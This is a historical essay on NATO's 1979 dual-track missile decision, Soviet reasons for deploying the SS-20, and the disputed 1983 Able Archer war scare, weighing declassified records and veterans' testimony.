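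Belgium would accept its missiles after six months if the talks had made no progress, and the Netherlands would wait two years before deciding. So two of the five host countries, which were due to receive 96 cruise missiles between them, had not firmly agreed to the decision when NATO announced it. These reservations support Vigil's description of the decision's "fragility".

### What the papers say about Soviet motives

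One of the prepared answers from mid-1979 addresses why the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20 and a new bomber, the Backfire. It begins, "Of course, we really can't answer that question," and goes on to describe what the weapons could do. Elsewhere, the prepared answers describe the deployments as apparently larger than defense required and raise the "possibility" that Moscow was seeking an offensive capability.

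Most of the other papers avoid the question in a similar way. They warn that Soviet leaders might wrongly believe they could strike Western Europe from a "sanctuary", because NATO had no suitable weapon for hitting Soviet territory in return. This argument requires only that Soviet leaders might misjudge the American response in some future crisis, not that they want a war. If war did come, the new missiles would mainly be used to hit a limited number of military targets, mostly in the western Soviet Union. These strikes would be meant to warn Soviet leaders that general nuclear war was imminent unless they stopped and withdrew.

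American officials insisted that their strategic forces would defend Europe whether or not NATO had new missiles, and Aaron told the allies in November 1979 that the real danger was that Moscow might think otherwise. A weakness of this argument is that the officials had little evidence of such doubts in Moscow and plenty of evidence of them in Bonn. By pointing to Soviet misperception, they could give the West Germans what they wanted without admitting that the guarantee had weakened.

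Arva Floyd, a State Department analyst, thought Soviet planners wanted the SS-20 as insurance, not for blackmail, but he did not expect this to make bargaining easy. In his paper of August 1979, he predicted that Moscow would use negotiations to protect the SS-20 and to stop or delay NATO's missiles, starting with a simple offer designed to win over West European opinion. On 6 October, Brezhnev offered to reduce the medium-range weapons in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed nothing new. He left open whether SS-20 deployments would continue. Floyd had expected Moscow to offer a freeze rather than a cut, but he was right about the offer's aim and audience.

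American officials also predicted in their June options paper that the Pershing II would be "less alarming" to Moscow than the cruise missile, because they could present it as an upgrade of a missile already in Europe. But Soviet leaders came to fear the Pershing II more.

### How much of the decision was a hedge

The package had the form of a hedge, giving NATO missiles if Moscow proved hostile and a forum for negotiating limits if Moscow was willing to deal. But the officials who designed it spent more time managing one another's doubts than weighing those two possibilities. Burr concludes that the Carter administration came to see deployment as necessary for political and diplomatic reasons. The missiles were meant to give West Germany concrete reassurance. Ericson and Vest wrote in their 1978 briefing paper that the country might "never be wholly satisfied" with American guarantees and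 had always needed "periodic reassurances (some in concrete form)".

Secrecy somewhat exaggerates this impression. Before releasing the papers, Pentagon officials removed most of the review's section on deployment alternatives and much about targets and the size of each force, but they left in more of the alliance politics. Many of the surviving cables also come from diplomats, whose job was to keep the allies together. Fuller records might show a larger role for military reasoning. Spohr Readman's *Conflict and cooperation in intra-alliance nuclear politics* (2011), which uses archives from several NATO countries, traces personal, bureaucratic and national politics in the decision as well as alliance politics.

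NATO would probably have adopted something close to the same package even if it had known what Moscow wanted. If its ministers had learned in 1979 that Floyd was right, Britain's Vulcan bombers would still have been near retirement, and Schmidt would still have doubted the Americans. According to the prepared answers, NATO would have been considering new weapons "even if the Soviets had not modernized" theirs. If the ministers had learned instead that Moscow did intend blackmail, they would still have had to offer talks, because the West German, Dutch and Belgian governments could hardly have defended the missiles at home without talks.

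That is how a good hedge should work, but here it was largely a by-product of compromise. Governments that disagreed about missiles and talks settled on having both, much as they had in the Harmel Report of 1967. Only the eventual size of the deployment depended on learning more about Moscow, since the alliance said it might adjust the number of missiles in light of what the Soviet Union agreed to.

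### Why NATO could not rule out zero

The ministers declared that a commitment to deploy the missiles was "necessary" for deterrence and defense, which implied that NATO needed them whatever the Soviet Union conceded. Yet NATO never excluded the zero option, under which it would deploy none if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* calls this an insufficiently understood paradox and argues that the governments lacked the political will to rule the option out.

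In secret they came close to doing so. The Special Group, the committee that planned NATO's arms control position, reported in September 1979 that arms control "must be a complement to, not a substitute for," new missiles, and that the need for the missiles stood "on its own, independent from arms control". The prepared answers of mid-1979 say that the missiles were not "bargaining chips" in any sense. But the Dutch representative said that the passage he wanted to quote, about suspending NATO's plans, came from the same Special Group report. If he was quoting it correctly, the report contained both positions.

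West German officials also wanted to mention zero publicly, hoping to calm antinuclear feeling. Schmidt authorized a sentence saying that "theoretically, total elimination" of the Soviet missiles would make NATO's unnecessary. As Cary recounts, the Carter administration blocked all such language because it feared that unrealistic hopes for arms control would prevent deployment. In the communiqué, NATO said only that successful talks could "modify the scale" of what it needed.

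NATO had two kinds of reasons for the missiles. One was the gap in flexible response, which came from strategic parity and NATO's aging bombers and would remain even if every SS-20 disappeared. The other was the SS-20 itself, which was much easier to explain to voters and which the public communiqué emphasized. On the day of the decision, the West German foreign ministry compared the communiqué with the secret decision document and found that NATO had left out or reworded passages on the strategic reasons. Once the public understood the missiles as an answer to the SS-20, a government that ruled out zero missiles on both sides would have had to say that it wanted NATO's missiles even if the SS-20s were gone. NATO's offer of equal ceilings did not help such a government, because zero on both sides would also meet that condition.

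Leaving the zero option vague seemed safe, since hardly anyone expected Moscow to scrap missiles it had just built. The American drafters wrote that "realistically" they did not expect talks to remove the need for some deployment. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* treats the result as a classic case of an improbable event with a large impact, and argues that the 1987 treaty brought NATO closer to an existential crisis. It may underrate the risk of being explicit. The Dutch and the Belgians were already hesitating to host missiles, and an outright refusal of zero in 1979 could have lost them both. West Germany's condition that others share the hosting would then perhaps have depended on Italy alone.

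Schmidt had privately believed in the strategic reasons as firmly as anyone. In May 1987, when a treaty on the zero option looked likely, he published an article in the newspaper *Die Zeit* whose headline called it "in the German interest".

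## What Soviet records and testimony show about the SS-20

In 1979, American officials could describe what the SS-20 did but admitted they could not explain why the Soviet Union was deploying it. After about 1990, Soviet generals, weapons experts and party officials began to offer explanations. They disagreed with one another, and none produced a document from the time of the decision. But their accounts are the best available check on whether NATO had judged Soviet intentions correctly.

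### The witnesses and the missing files

The largest body of testimony comes from the BDM study, which the contractor BDM carried out for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. John Hines, a former American army officer who spoke Russian, led the project. In the first half of the 1990s, he and his colleagues interviewed 22 people from the Soviet side and seven Americans, including Harold Brown and Zbigniew Brzezinski. Andrian Danilevich, a general who had directed the writing of the General Staff's secret manual on strategy, gave five interviews between 1990 and 1994. A.S. Kalashnikov, who had tested missiles, and Vitalii Kataev, the party official whose papers Podvig later used, both gave interviews in 1993.

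The interview records in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* vary in quality. Some come from tapes, others from notes, and a few from what the interviewer remembered shortly afterward. Many of the Soviet witnesses disliked tape recorders, and several early interviewees were not convinced that the Cold War was over. Hines tried to question people away from their colleagues so that they would not match their stories, but he did not always succeed.

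In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton survey the other sources. Former members of the Warsaw Pact have opened most of their files on the alliance. These are useful but mostly contain what Soviet leaders told allies they wanted to persuade. Several Soviet insiders published memoirs, and Anatoly Chernyaev, later an aide to Gorbachev, kept a diary. In the 1990s, historians brought veterans of the Carter and Brezhnev governments together to discuss the collapse of détente, and in 2006 retired planners from both alliances met in Stockholm.

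The General Staff's archives are still closed, so historians must rely on witnesses' memories for the motives behind the SS-20. The witnesses spoke more than fifteen years after the first deployments, when they knew that the Soviet Union had scrapped the missiles under a treaty. Many of them resented that treaty, and some also had old rivals to blame.

### Why the Soviet Union built the SS-20

Kalashnikov gave the most ordinary explanation, that the military wanted a mobile, solid-fuel missile to replace the SS-4 and SS-5 aimed at Europe. Those older missiles used liquid fuel, took too long to prepare for launch and stood on open launchers or in weak silos. Engineers could produce a suitable missile by removing a stage from an existing intercontinental one, the SS-16, to shorten its range. According to Kalashnikov, SALT II had banned the SS-16, so the Soviet Union could convert 60 existing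 missiles, and officials prepared the necessary decree within days. The ban cannot fully explain the decision, because Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II three years after the first SS-20s entered service. Kalashnikov still listed the SS-20 among the most destabilizing Soviet weapons.

Kataev was more critical. In the interview record that the Pentagon released as OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, he called the deployment in Europe "thoughtless" and compared it to the decision to build the Krasnoyarsk radar, which broke the ABM Treaty. He said the Soviet government had no proper structure for such choices, and that three or four men made them, often without weighing the options. These were a secretary of the Central Committee, the defense minister, the party secretary for the defense industry, and the head of the commission that ran military production.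 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and KGB head Yuri Andropov were more likely to join them when a question involved doctrine or arms control. If the smaller group handled the SS-20 deployment, as Kataev implied, perhaps nobody responsible for relations with the West reviewed it.

It is less certain that Brezhnev had no part in the decision. Savranskaya and Blanton take Kataev to mean that officials below the political level made it. But when Hines said he assumed the Central Committee secretary on Kataev's list was the general secretary, which would mean Brezhnev, Kataev did not correct him.

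Other witnesses also described an arms industry that had escaped control. Dmitrii Ustinov had supervised it for the party before he became defense minister in 1976, so he would have belonged to Kataev's small group in either job. Danilevich complained that under Ustinov the weapons came first and planners built the strategic objectives around them. Kataev told of a factory director who asked Ustinov to take a few dozen missiles that the army did not need. When Ustinov hesitated, the director asked how else he was to feed the working class. (These were heavy strategic missiles, not SS-20s.)

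Andrew Marshall, who had commissioned the study, was not entirely persuaded that industry had so much power, according to the National Security Archive. Retired generals had a reason to blame factory managers for a buildup that had helped ruin the country. Kataev had less reason to blame them, since he had spent his career in the party department that oversaw the defense industry.

Danilevich's account comes closest to what West German officials had feared. He said in September 1992 that the SS-20 was a breakthrough and that "we were immediately able to hold all of Europe hostage". Burr considers this "probably a retrospective exaggeration". Danilevich added that any temporary lead in technology allowed a country to apply political pressure, though he was speaking of the arms race in general. He also admitted that he and his colleagues had not anticipated some of the consequences, and that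 the Pershing II made them rethink the decision. If the Soviet government had carefully planned to intimidate Western Europe, it would probably have considered how NATO might respond.

Some historians, especially in Germany, believe there was a deliberate plan in which Brezhnev pursued détente partly to weaken Western defenses while his forces acquired the means to destroy NATO's nuclear weapons in a first strike. They draw on East German records of what Soviet officials told their allies, and on Soviet party orders for propaganda in the West, including one that the leadership issued on 8 October 1979, two days after Brezhnev offered to reduce his medium-range missiles. This is good evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to keep their advantage and worked hard to turn Western opinion against NATO's missiles. But much of it dates from after NATO began planning those missiles, so it is weaker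 evidence of why the Soviet Union built the SS-20 several years earlier.

For *The Development of the SS-20* (1998), Cant interviewed three former insiders in Moscow, among them Nikolai Detinov, a general who had worked on arms control. Earlier writers had stressed two causes, Soviet strategy for a European war and the American refusal to let the SALT limits cover nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles based near the Soviet Union. Cant found that both had inclined the Soviet Union toward a new missile, but that they had less direct influence than those writers thought, and less than rivalries and personal relationships within the Soviet elite.

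These explanations can be combined. Designers and officials could have pushed through a replacement for an obsolete missile without considering its political purpose. The General Staff then found that it had a much better weapon, and the party's propagandists set out to protect it. On this account, Soviet leaders acquired the means to try to hold Europe hostage, even if nobody had set out to do so.

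### Soviet reactions to NATO's plan

In his speech of 6 October 1979, Brezhnev accused NATO of seeking military superiority. He offered to cut medium-range weapons if NATO deployed nothing new. He also promised to withdraw 20,000 Soviet troops from East Germany.

After NATO went ahead, Soviet leaders complained that the alliance had destroyed the basis for talks. They made this argument in a February 1980 message to two Western social democrats, Willy Brandt and Kalevi Sorsa of Finland. Any negotiation, they wrote, would now deal only with cuts in Soviet forces while the United States prepared new missiles. The message is in Bukovsky Archive's *Brandt / Sorsa* (2016), part of an online collection of party papers that the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky copied after the Soviet collapse. The Soviet leaders were writing to politicians who might oppose the deployment, so the message is a poor guide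 to what they said in private. Their objection was still reasonable, given NATO's demand for equal ceilings.

Danilevich said that the Pershing II, the more feared of the two American missiles, could reach vital regions in six minutes, while Soviet missiles needed 32 to 35 minutes to reach targets in the United States. He said it threatened the country's "administrative-political centers", meaning that it might kill the leadership before anyone could order a response. Gorbachev later called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple". Danilevich also gave the six-minute figure for cruise missiles, which cannot be right, because they flew at about the speed of an airliner. He worried that Soviet air defenses could not detect them.

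American specialists thought this fear was mistaken because, at its official range of about 1,800 kilometers, a Pershing II in West Germany could not reach Moscow. Savranskaya and Blanton report that Soviet leaders never believed the American estimates of the missile's range and accuracy. But one Soviet expert, Kalashnikov, told his interviewers that NATO's medium-range missiles, with ranges of up to 2,000 kilometers, had posed no threat. Western Europeans were already in a similar position because of the SS-20, which Cant estimates could reach Britain in 15 to 20 minutes.

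Most of this testimony describes fears from after 1979, and the alarm of 1983 probably affected how people remembered them. In August 1979, Floyd expected a milder reaction. He wrote that the new missiles would give Soviet leaders an "uneasy sense" that NATO was about to challenge them in a category of weapons where they had always been ahead.

### The invasion of Afghanistan

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan two weeks after NATO's decision, and some people have blamed the decision for the invasion. They argue that Soviet leaders had held back partly to protect their relations with the West, but decided they had nothing left to protect once NATO chose to deploy its missiles. Burr mentions that some in Moscow saw the decision as the "last drop", but his only source is a history by Alexander Lyakhovsky, a Russian general.

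Events in Kabul explain the invasion better. From March to October 1979, Soviet leaders repeatedly refused Afghan requests for troops. Gromyko's deputy, Georgy Kornienko, recalls in a memoir excerpted as *When and Why the Decision to Send Troops Was Made* (1994) that he and Gromyko agreed throughout this period that sending troops was out of the question. Then Hafizullah Amin seized power from the Afghan president, Nur Muhammad Taraki, and had him killed. After that, Gromyko stopped discussing the subject with Kornienko. According to the National Security Archive, both Gromyko and Kornienko later described the murder as the turning point for Brezhnev.

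Soviet leaders also decided to intervene in Afghanistan before the ministers met in Brussels. Bukovsky Archive's *Send special detachment to Afghanistan* (2016) records that on 6 December the Politburo agreed to a proposal from the KGB and the military to send a special detachment there. On 8 December, Andropov and Ustinov, with Gromyko going along, persuaded Brezhnev to accept a much larger operation. The Politburo's vaguely worded approval of measures concerning "the situation in A" is dated 12 December, which happens to be the date of NATO's decision (Bukovsky Archive, *Situation in "A"*, 2016).

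Soviet leaders could see NATO's decision coming, so it could have influenced the invasion despite this order of events. Brezhnev's October offer had failed to stop it. Kornienko also recalled that by December Gromyko had given up on relations with the United States, probably in part because of NATO's missiles and the American Senate's delay in approving SALT II. It is therefore plausible that the expected deployment made Soviet leaders think they had less to lose by invading. But there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union would have stayed out of Afghanistan if NATO had postponed its decision, as Denmark had wanted.

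### The General Staff's studies of nuclear war

By the time the SS-20 appeared, some Soviet planners had already concluded that a nuclear war in Europe could not be won. Vitalii Tsygichko, a colonel who modeled such wars for the General Staff, described two studies, from 1968 and 1972. Soviet plans assumed that armies would advance about 150 kilometers a day, but the studies found that they would advance less than 50 on a nuclear battlefield and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Soviet models also predicted that if Soviet forces hit every NATO airfield with nuclear weapons, the fallout would reach Soviet allies and the Soviet Union itself.

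Also in 1972, the General Staff held an exercise for the country's leaders that began with an American first strike. Danilevich recalled telling them that the strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength. Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. His hand trembled, and he asked the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, several times whether this was really only an exercise. The Pentagon released two versions of Danilevich's interview. In one, Brezhnev addresses Grechko correctly as Andrei Antonovich, and in the other as Grigorii Mikhailovich, so the dialogue is best not taken word for word.

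Danilevich had written the summary of the findings, but it never circulated because his superiors thought it would damage morale. In later studies, analysts assumed that more warheads would fail or miss, which made nuclear war look less terrible. Communist doctrine was another obstacle. Veterans at the Stockholm meeting explained that official war plans had to end in victory because the party expected socialism to prevail in any war with capitalism.

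Western analysts, including Team B, therefore saw confident plans and military writings, but not the studies that contradicted them. Soviet officials also had a reason to hide their doubts. Danilevich said they publicly threatened an all-out response to even a limited American strike in the hope of deterring one.

The witnesses disagree about how far the rethinking had gone by 1979. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who led the General Staff from 1984, said that by the early 1970s even conservative generals saw no real military use for nuclear weapons. Danilevich denied that the General Staff had ever reached that conclusion. He said that until the early 1980s planners thought the Soviet Union might survive a nuclear war and could win one by striking first. He said the firm finding that nuclear use would be catastrophic came in 1981. Akhromeev was advising Gorbachev when he gave his account and may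 have made the generals sound wiser than they had been. The case for an early change of mind is strongest for a war in Europe, which Tsygichko's studies addressed directly.

Doubts about nuclear war gave Soviet planners a reason to try to win without nuclear weapons. According to Danilevich, the General Staff expected in the early 1970s that a European war would turn nuclear within hours or days. By 1979 it believed that the whole first operation, reaching into France, might remain conventional. He insisted that the plan was for a counteroffensive after a NATO attack. The operation could succeed only if NATO did not use its nuclear weapons, and a missile able to destroy those weapons would help prevent their use. This is close to Floyd's view of the SS-20 as insurance, but the advance would still have threatened West Germany, which lay in its path.

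### What NATO could have known in 1979

Floyd had no access to Soviet archives, but later testimony supports his reading of the SS-20 better than it supports the theory of planned blackmail. NATO ministers could not have known that his reading was the better one, because the suppressed studies and how a few men had approved the missile were secrets in Moscow.

Some useful evidence did reach the West. Ryszard Kuklinski, a Polish colonel, passed secret Warsaw Pact documents to the United States throughout the 1970s. A CIA collection based on such reporting describes "a certain sense of desperation" among Soviet planners facing NATO's air power. In a speech at Tula in January 1977, Brezhnev denied that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority. Savranskaya and Blanton think that American foreign policy experts largely ignored him because they were busy arguing about Team B. There was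 some reason to doubt his denial. Asked years later whether the Soviet Union had sought nuclear superiority, Danilevich answered, "Of course we strove to achieve superiority, just like you did."

If Kataev was right, Soviet leaders approved the SS-20 without agreeing on a political purpose for it, so better spying would not have settled what they intended to do with it. They could still have found a purpose later. This is a good argument for hedging, because a government facing such a rival has to prepare for what the rival's weapons make possible.

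NATO had less basis for its worry that Moscow might expect to fight a nuclear war in Europe without Soviet territory being hit. Danilevich said that for most of the 1970s the General Staff dismissed Western ideas about limited nuclear war as deception or academic theory, and expected any nuclear use to lead to an all-out exchange. The General Staff began to consider limited nuclear war only in about 1979, and few officers thought such a war would stay limited. Soviet planners do not seem to have shared West German doubts about the American guarantee.

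The most avoidable mistake was the American prediction that the Pershing II would alarm Moscow less than the cruise missile. NATO's planners wanted the Pershing for its speed, and they could have worked out without Soviet documents that such a fast missile would alarm the people within its range.

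## What intelligence reviews show about the 1983 war scare

The first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany in late November 1983, when relations between Washington and Moscow were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis. Earlier that month, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83, some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had armed their aircraft and prepared to use nuclear weapons. If Soviet leaders expected an attack, partly because of NATO's new missiles, then the arming track carried a risk of war that the planners of 1979 had left out of their papers. American intelligence officials reviewed the episode several times between 1984 and 1990 and reached opposite conclusions, and historians still disagree about it.

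### From RYaN to the first Pershings

In 1981 the KGB, still under Andropov, began a program to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. It became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet and allied agents had to look for signs such as full parking lots at government offices, blood drives, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock, according to the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). The KGB also developed a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength using 40,000 weighted factors. It was meant to warn if the Soviet Union fell so far behind that striking first might be justified. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that by 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45 percent of American power.

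Andropov succeeded Brezhnev as Soviet leader in November 1982. In March 1983, President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defenses against ballistic missiles. Warsaw Pact officials worried that the accurate new long-range missiles in the American buildup might destroy most of the Soviet arsenal in a first strike, and that SDI might then stop whatever the Soviet Union fired back. Reagan thought SDI could take twenty years or more to develop.

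The American military was also probing Soviet defenses. In the summer of 1983 its aircraft came close to Soviet airspace about 70 times a month, according to Greiner, and Soviet border forces grew nervous. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet air controllers had mistaken it for an American reconnaissance plane. Reagan and his officials kept calling the attack deliberate murder even after their intelligence agencies had evidence that it was a mistake.

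Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a new Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and ground radar operators confirmed this 17 minutes later. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for a rocket's exhaust. In the popular version, told in The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, Petrov broke protocol by not informing his superiors and so averted a panicked retaliation. But Miles writes that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's conclusion immediately. If Miles is right, other Soviet officers also found an American attack hard to believe.

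American troops invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada in late October, and Able Archer followed in early November. On 22 November the West German parliament approved the new missiles. The first Pershing IIs arrived, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks.

### What Able Archer 83 rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise in which headquarters staffs practiced the messages and procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it was the last part of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of maneuvers with real troops. In the scenario, wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen drew in the superpowers, and Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On 4 November they attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons and then fired nuclear weapons at Eastern European cities. When this failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out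 attack.

The 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones in ways that interested Soviet listeners. In previous years, NATO forces had started at General Alert, the highest stage of readiness. This time, messages sent beforehand moved them on paper from normal readiness through each stage. NATO had also changed the procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. These details come from a British intelligence report of March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive. Jones and colleagues add that commanders practiced moving to alternate war headquarters and that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Earlier that autumn, 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

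Someone monitoring NATO's communications would therefore have heard messages, some in unfamiliar formats, that seemed to show the alliance leaving peacetime step by step. Soviet officers knew that an exercise could hide an attack because their own forces had used exercises as cover before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. As a precaution, the White House kept Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of Able Archer to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

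### The aircraft on alert

The most detailed account of the Soviet response is a January 1989 memorandum by Leonard Perroots, an Air Force general who was the intelligence chief for American air forces in Europe in 1983. He wrote it shortly before he retired. State Department historians printed it in 2021, in an *Editorial Note* at the end of a volume of official documents.

On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied to the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were involved. One squadron asked permission to leave off its radar-jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the squadron's crews were loading real weapons in a combination they had never carried before.

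Perroots learned of the alert on 5 November. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer, and advised him to watch closely without putting American aircraft on a real alert. Another intelligence report, which came only on 2 December, showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this in time.

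Both sides of the later dispute accept the main facts. Relations were very tense, RYaN existed, and Soviet commanders reacted more strongly to Able Archer than to earlier exercises. Some air units went on alert, and some units with long-range missiles raised their readiness. American forces did not raise their own readiness in response, and the alert ended within days. No released document shows that Soviet leaders ordered or discussed a first strike. The two sides disagree about what the people who ordered the alert believed and how far up the Soviet hierarchy any fear extended.

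### The estimate of May 1984

American intelligence agencies made their first joint assessment of the war scare in the CIA's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984). Able Archer was a small part of its subject, which also included a large naval exercise, SS-20 launches and Soviet pressure on air traffic to Berlin. The analysts believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. They thought Moscow was spreading talk of war mainly to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements.

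The analysts had several reasons. They saw no preparations for war across the Soviet armed forces as a whole, and no fear in Soviet diplomatic messages. Soviet leaders had also passed up several chances to pick a quarrel. In March 1984, for example, they did nothing when a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua. The analysts argued that Moscow's decision to limit the Able Archer alert to selected air units showed that it did not expect a NATO attack.

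They were less confident later in the same document. They acknowledged that they had inadequate information about what Soviet leaders were thinking, and they had not compared Soviet military movements with the American and NATO movements that might have provoked them. They also thought it quite possible that propaganda had created "an atmosphere of anxiety" in the Soviet military and security services. But they were sure that Soviet leaders worried about the longer term, when the American buildup might leave the Soviet Union far behind.

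Most analysts seem to have agreed. At a meeting recorded in the CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report*, participants compared the war talk with Soviet campaigns of the 1920s and late 1940s, which they considered largely manipulative. One participant "disagreed strongly", apparently because he interpreted those earlier scares differently.

### The advisory board's report of 1990

When Perroots retired, he sent his memorandum to several officials and to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel outside the agencies that advises the president. This led to the board's report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The board spent a year reading hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It concluded that Soviet leaders had believed the chances of an American first strike were growing, perhaps "under cover of a routine training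 exercise". The board thought the United States may have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

The board had sources that the analysts of 1984 lacked. The best known was Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had spied for Britain and defected in 1985, bringing documents about RYaN. He reported that Moscow had told its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack and that their replies made the fear worse. KGB posts had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it, and officials in Moscow then treated it as confirmation.

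But Gordievsky knew nothing of the air force alert, and he suspected that the fuss over RYaN might be an internal political ploy. Information about the alert came from intercepted Soviet communications. The board had two largely separate bodies of evidence, one about fear in the KGB and one about aircraft, and inferred that they were connected. It wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that Able Archer was cover for a real attack, and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. It had not interviewed any Soviet officials, and recommended that the government do so.

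The board mainly criticized the 1984 analysts' method, faulting them for defending one interpretation and explaining away the evidence against it. For example, they had inferred from the limited alert that Moscow was not afraid, without working out what a frightened Soviet military would have done differently.

The report stayed secret until October 2015, when the National Security Archive obtained it after a twelve-year effort. The State Department removed the *Editorial Note*, with Perroots's memorandum, from its official history after courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original. The archive republished the 15 pages in November 2025. They include the 1989 reply to Perroots, in which CIA officials called the alert "worrisome" and accepted his complaint that warnings had reached him too late, but saw no reason to change the overall judgment of 1984. The State Department's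 historians concluded that the available evidence does not make clear why the Soviets responded as they did.

### The case against a war scare

Miles argues that the board relied on American and British sources to describe what people in Moscow thought, and that evidence from Eastern European archives and Soviet veterans supports a different account. He builds on earlier work by Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny, Gordon Barrass and others.

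Miles begins with RYaN, which many authors believe raised the alarm. In 1983 it was still a research project inside a KGB institute. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about it had yet to be made. The participating services did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". Miles thinks no Soviet leader would have started a nuclear war on the basis of such a system.

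East German and Czechoslovak military files also show little alarm. East German officers knew Able Archer's script in advance and noted that the nuclear part reflected the exercise's training purpose rather than NATO's actual view of the world. The Czechoslovak report on the exercise is barely over a page. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war.

The most persuasive evidence concerns the Politburo, whose approval a preemptive strike would have required. It held an emergency meeting the day after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Andropov was too ill to attend, but his guards recalled no emergency visits to his bedside. Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, and Kornienko, the deputy foreign minister, said the exercise never came to their attention.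 General Danilevich remembered 1983 as a time of great tension but said there was never a "war scare".

Miles adds that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons. Officers who feared that the exercise was a cover for a nuclear attack would hardly have relaxed then. He also argues that a military expecting an American strike should have been much slower to dismiss the satellites' false alarm in September.

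Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The East German papers he cites describe an exercise that was still to come, so they cannot show how anyone reacted during it. The Czechoslovak report dates from 1984. Soviet commanders may also have withheld information from their allies, and the General Staff's files remain closed. Many of the veterans gave their interviews in 2007, and some had a reason to deny that they had panicked.

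The timing of the alert is less clear than Miles suggests. Jones and colleagues, citing the board's findings, report that the Soviet air force grounded nearly all its aircraft from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many as possible available for combat. American satellites photographed fully armed fighters at an East German base around 9 November. The dates of the exercise are also disputed. Intelligence reports of the time gave them as 2 to 11 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses an American Air Force report to argue that this is wrong.

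Those who believe the Soviet fear was real have one piece of Soviet evidence from within months of the scare. In February 1984 the General Staff's journal published an article by a Colonel Levadov, who wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had been so realistic that it was hard to tell them from preparation for large-scale aggression. But he opened by quoting the defense minister to the same effect, and the article is weak evidence of private fear because he was repeating his minister's line.

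The skeptics have the stronger argument about the top leadership, since Soviet leaders who thought a nuclear attack might come within days would probably have met to discuss it. But the skeptics have not shown that lower-level commanders were equally calm, and the air force did prepare to use nuclear weapons. Miles argues that the Soviets ordered the alerts because they knew about NATO's exercise and wanted to show that their forces were ready. That is plausible, but loading real weapons during secret alerts was an odd way to show readiness, and the Americans did not piece together one of those alerts until a month later. Greiner does not accept that 1983 was the most dangerous year of the Cold War, but believes that the generation that remembered Germany's surprise attack of 1941 was genuinely worried.

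### How much the missiles contributed

The Pershing II was not in Europe during Able Archer. The Pershing 1a missiles in the exercise had a maximum range of 740 kilometers and could not come close to Moscow. The board traced Soviet fear of a first strike to the late 1970s, several years before NATO's deployment. It cited a Soviet general who saw the nuclear targeting directive President Carter signed in 1980 as preparation for such a strike. RYaN began more than two years before NATO's new missiles arrived.

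But Soviet leaders knew the missiles were coming. Gordievsky, like Danilevich, reported that they feared a strike on the leadership, and he said they thought the United States could prepare a surprise attack in seven to ten days. In their 1989 reply to Perroots, CIA officials listed the start of NATO's deployment among the main causes of Soviet concern, along with Reagan's policies, new American long-range missiles, and the deaths of three Soviet leaders in less than three years. They suggested Andropov might have played up the threat to win the military's support for his rise to power. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought instability in the Kremlin was the main cause.

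These causes occurred together, so no one can say how much each contributed. If NATO had canceled the missiles in 1982, Soviet leaders would still have faced SDI, the probing flights and the struggle to succeed Brezhnev, and much of the fear would probably have remained. The missiles posed a more specific danger in a future crisis. A CIA study that the National Security Archive published in 2025 describes Soviet nuclear doctrine as strongly biased toward striking first once NATO's use of nuclear weapons seemed imminent, and concludes that the Pershing II gave Soviet commanders an additional incentive to strike first. That danger would have begun in 1984, when the missiles were in place.

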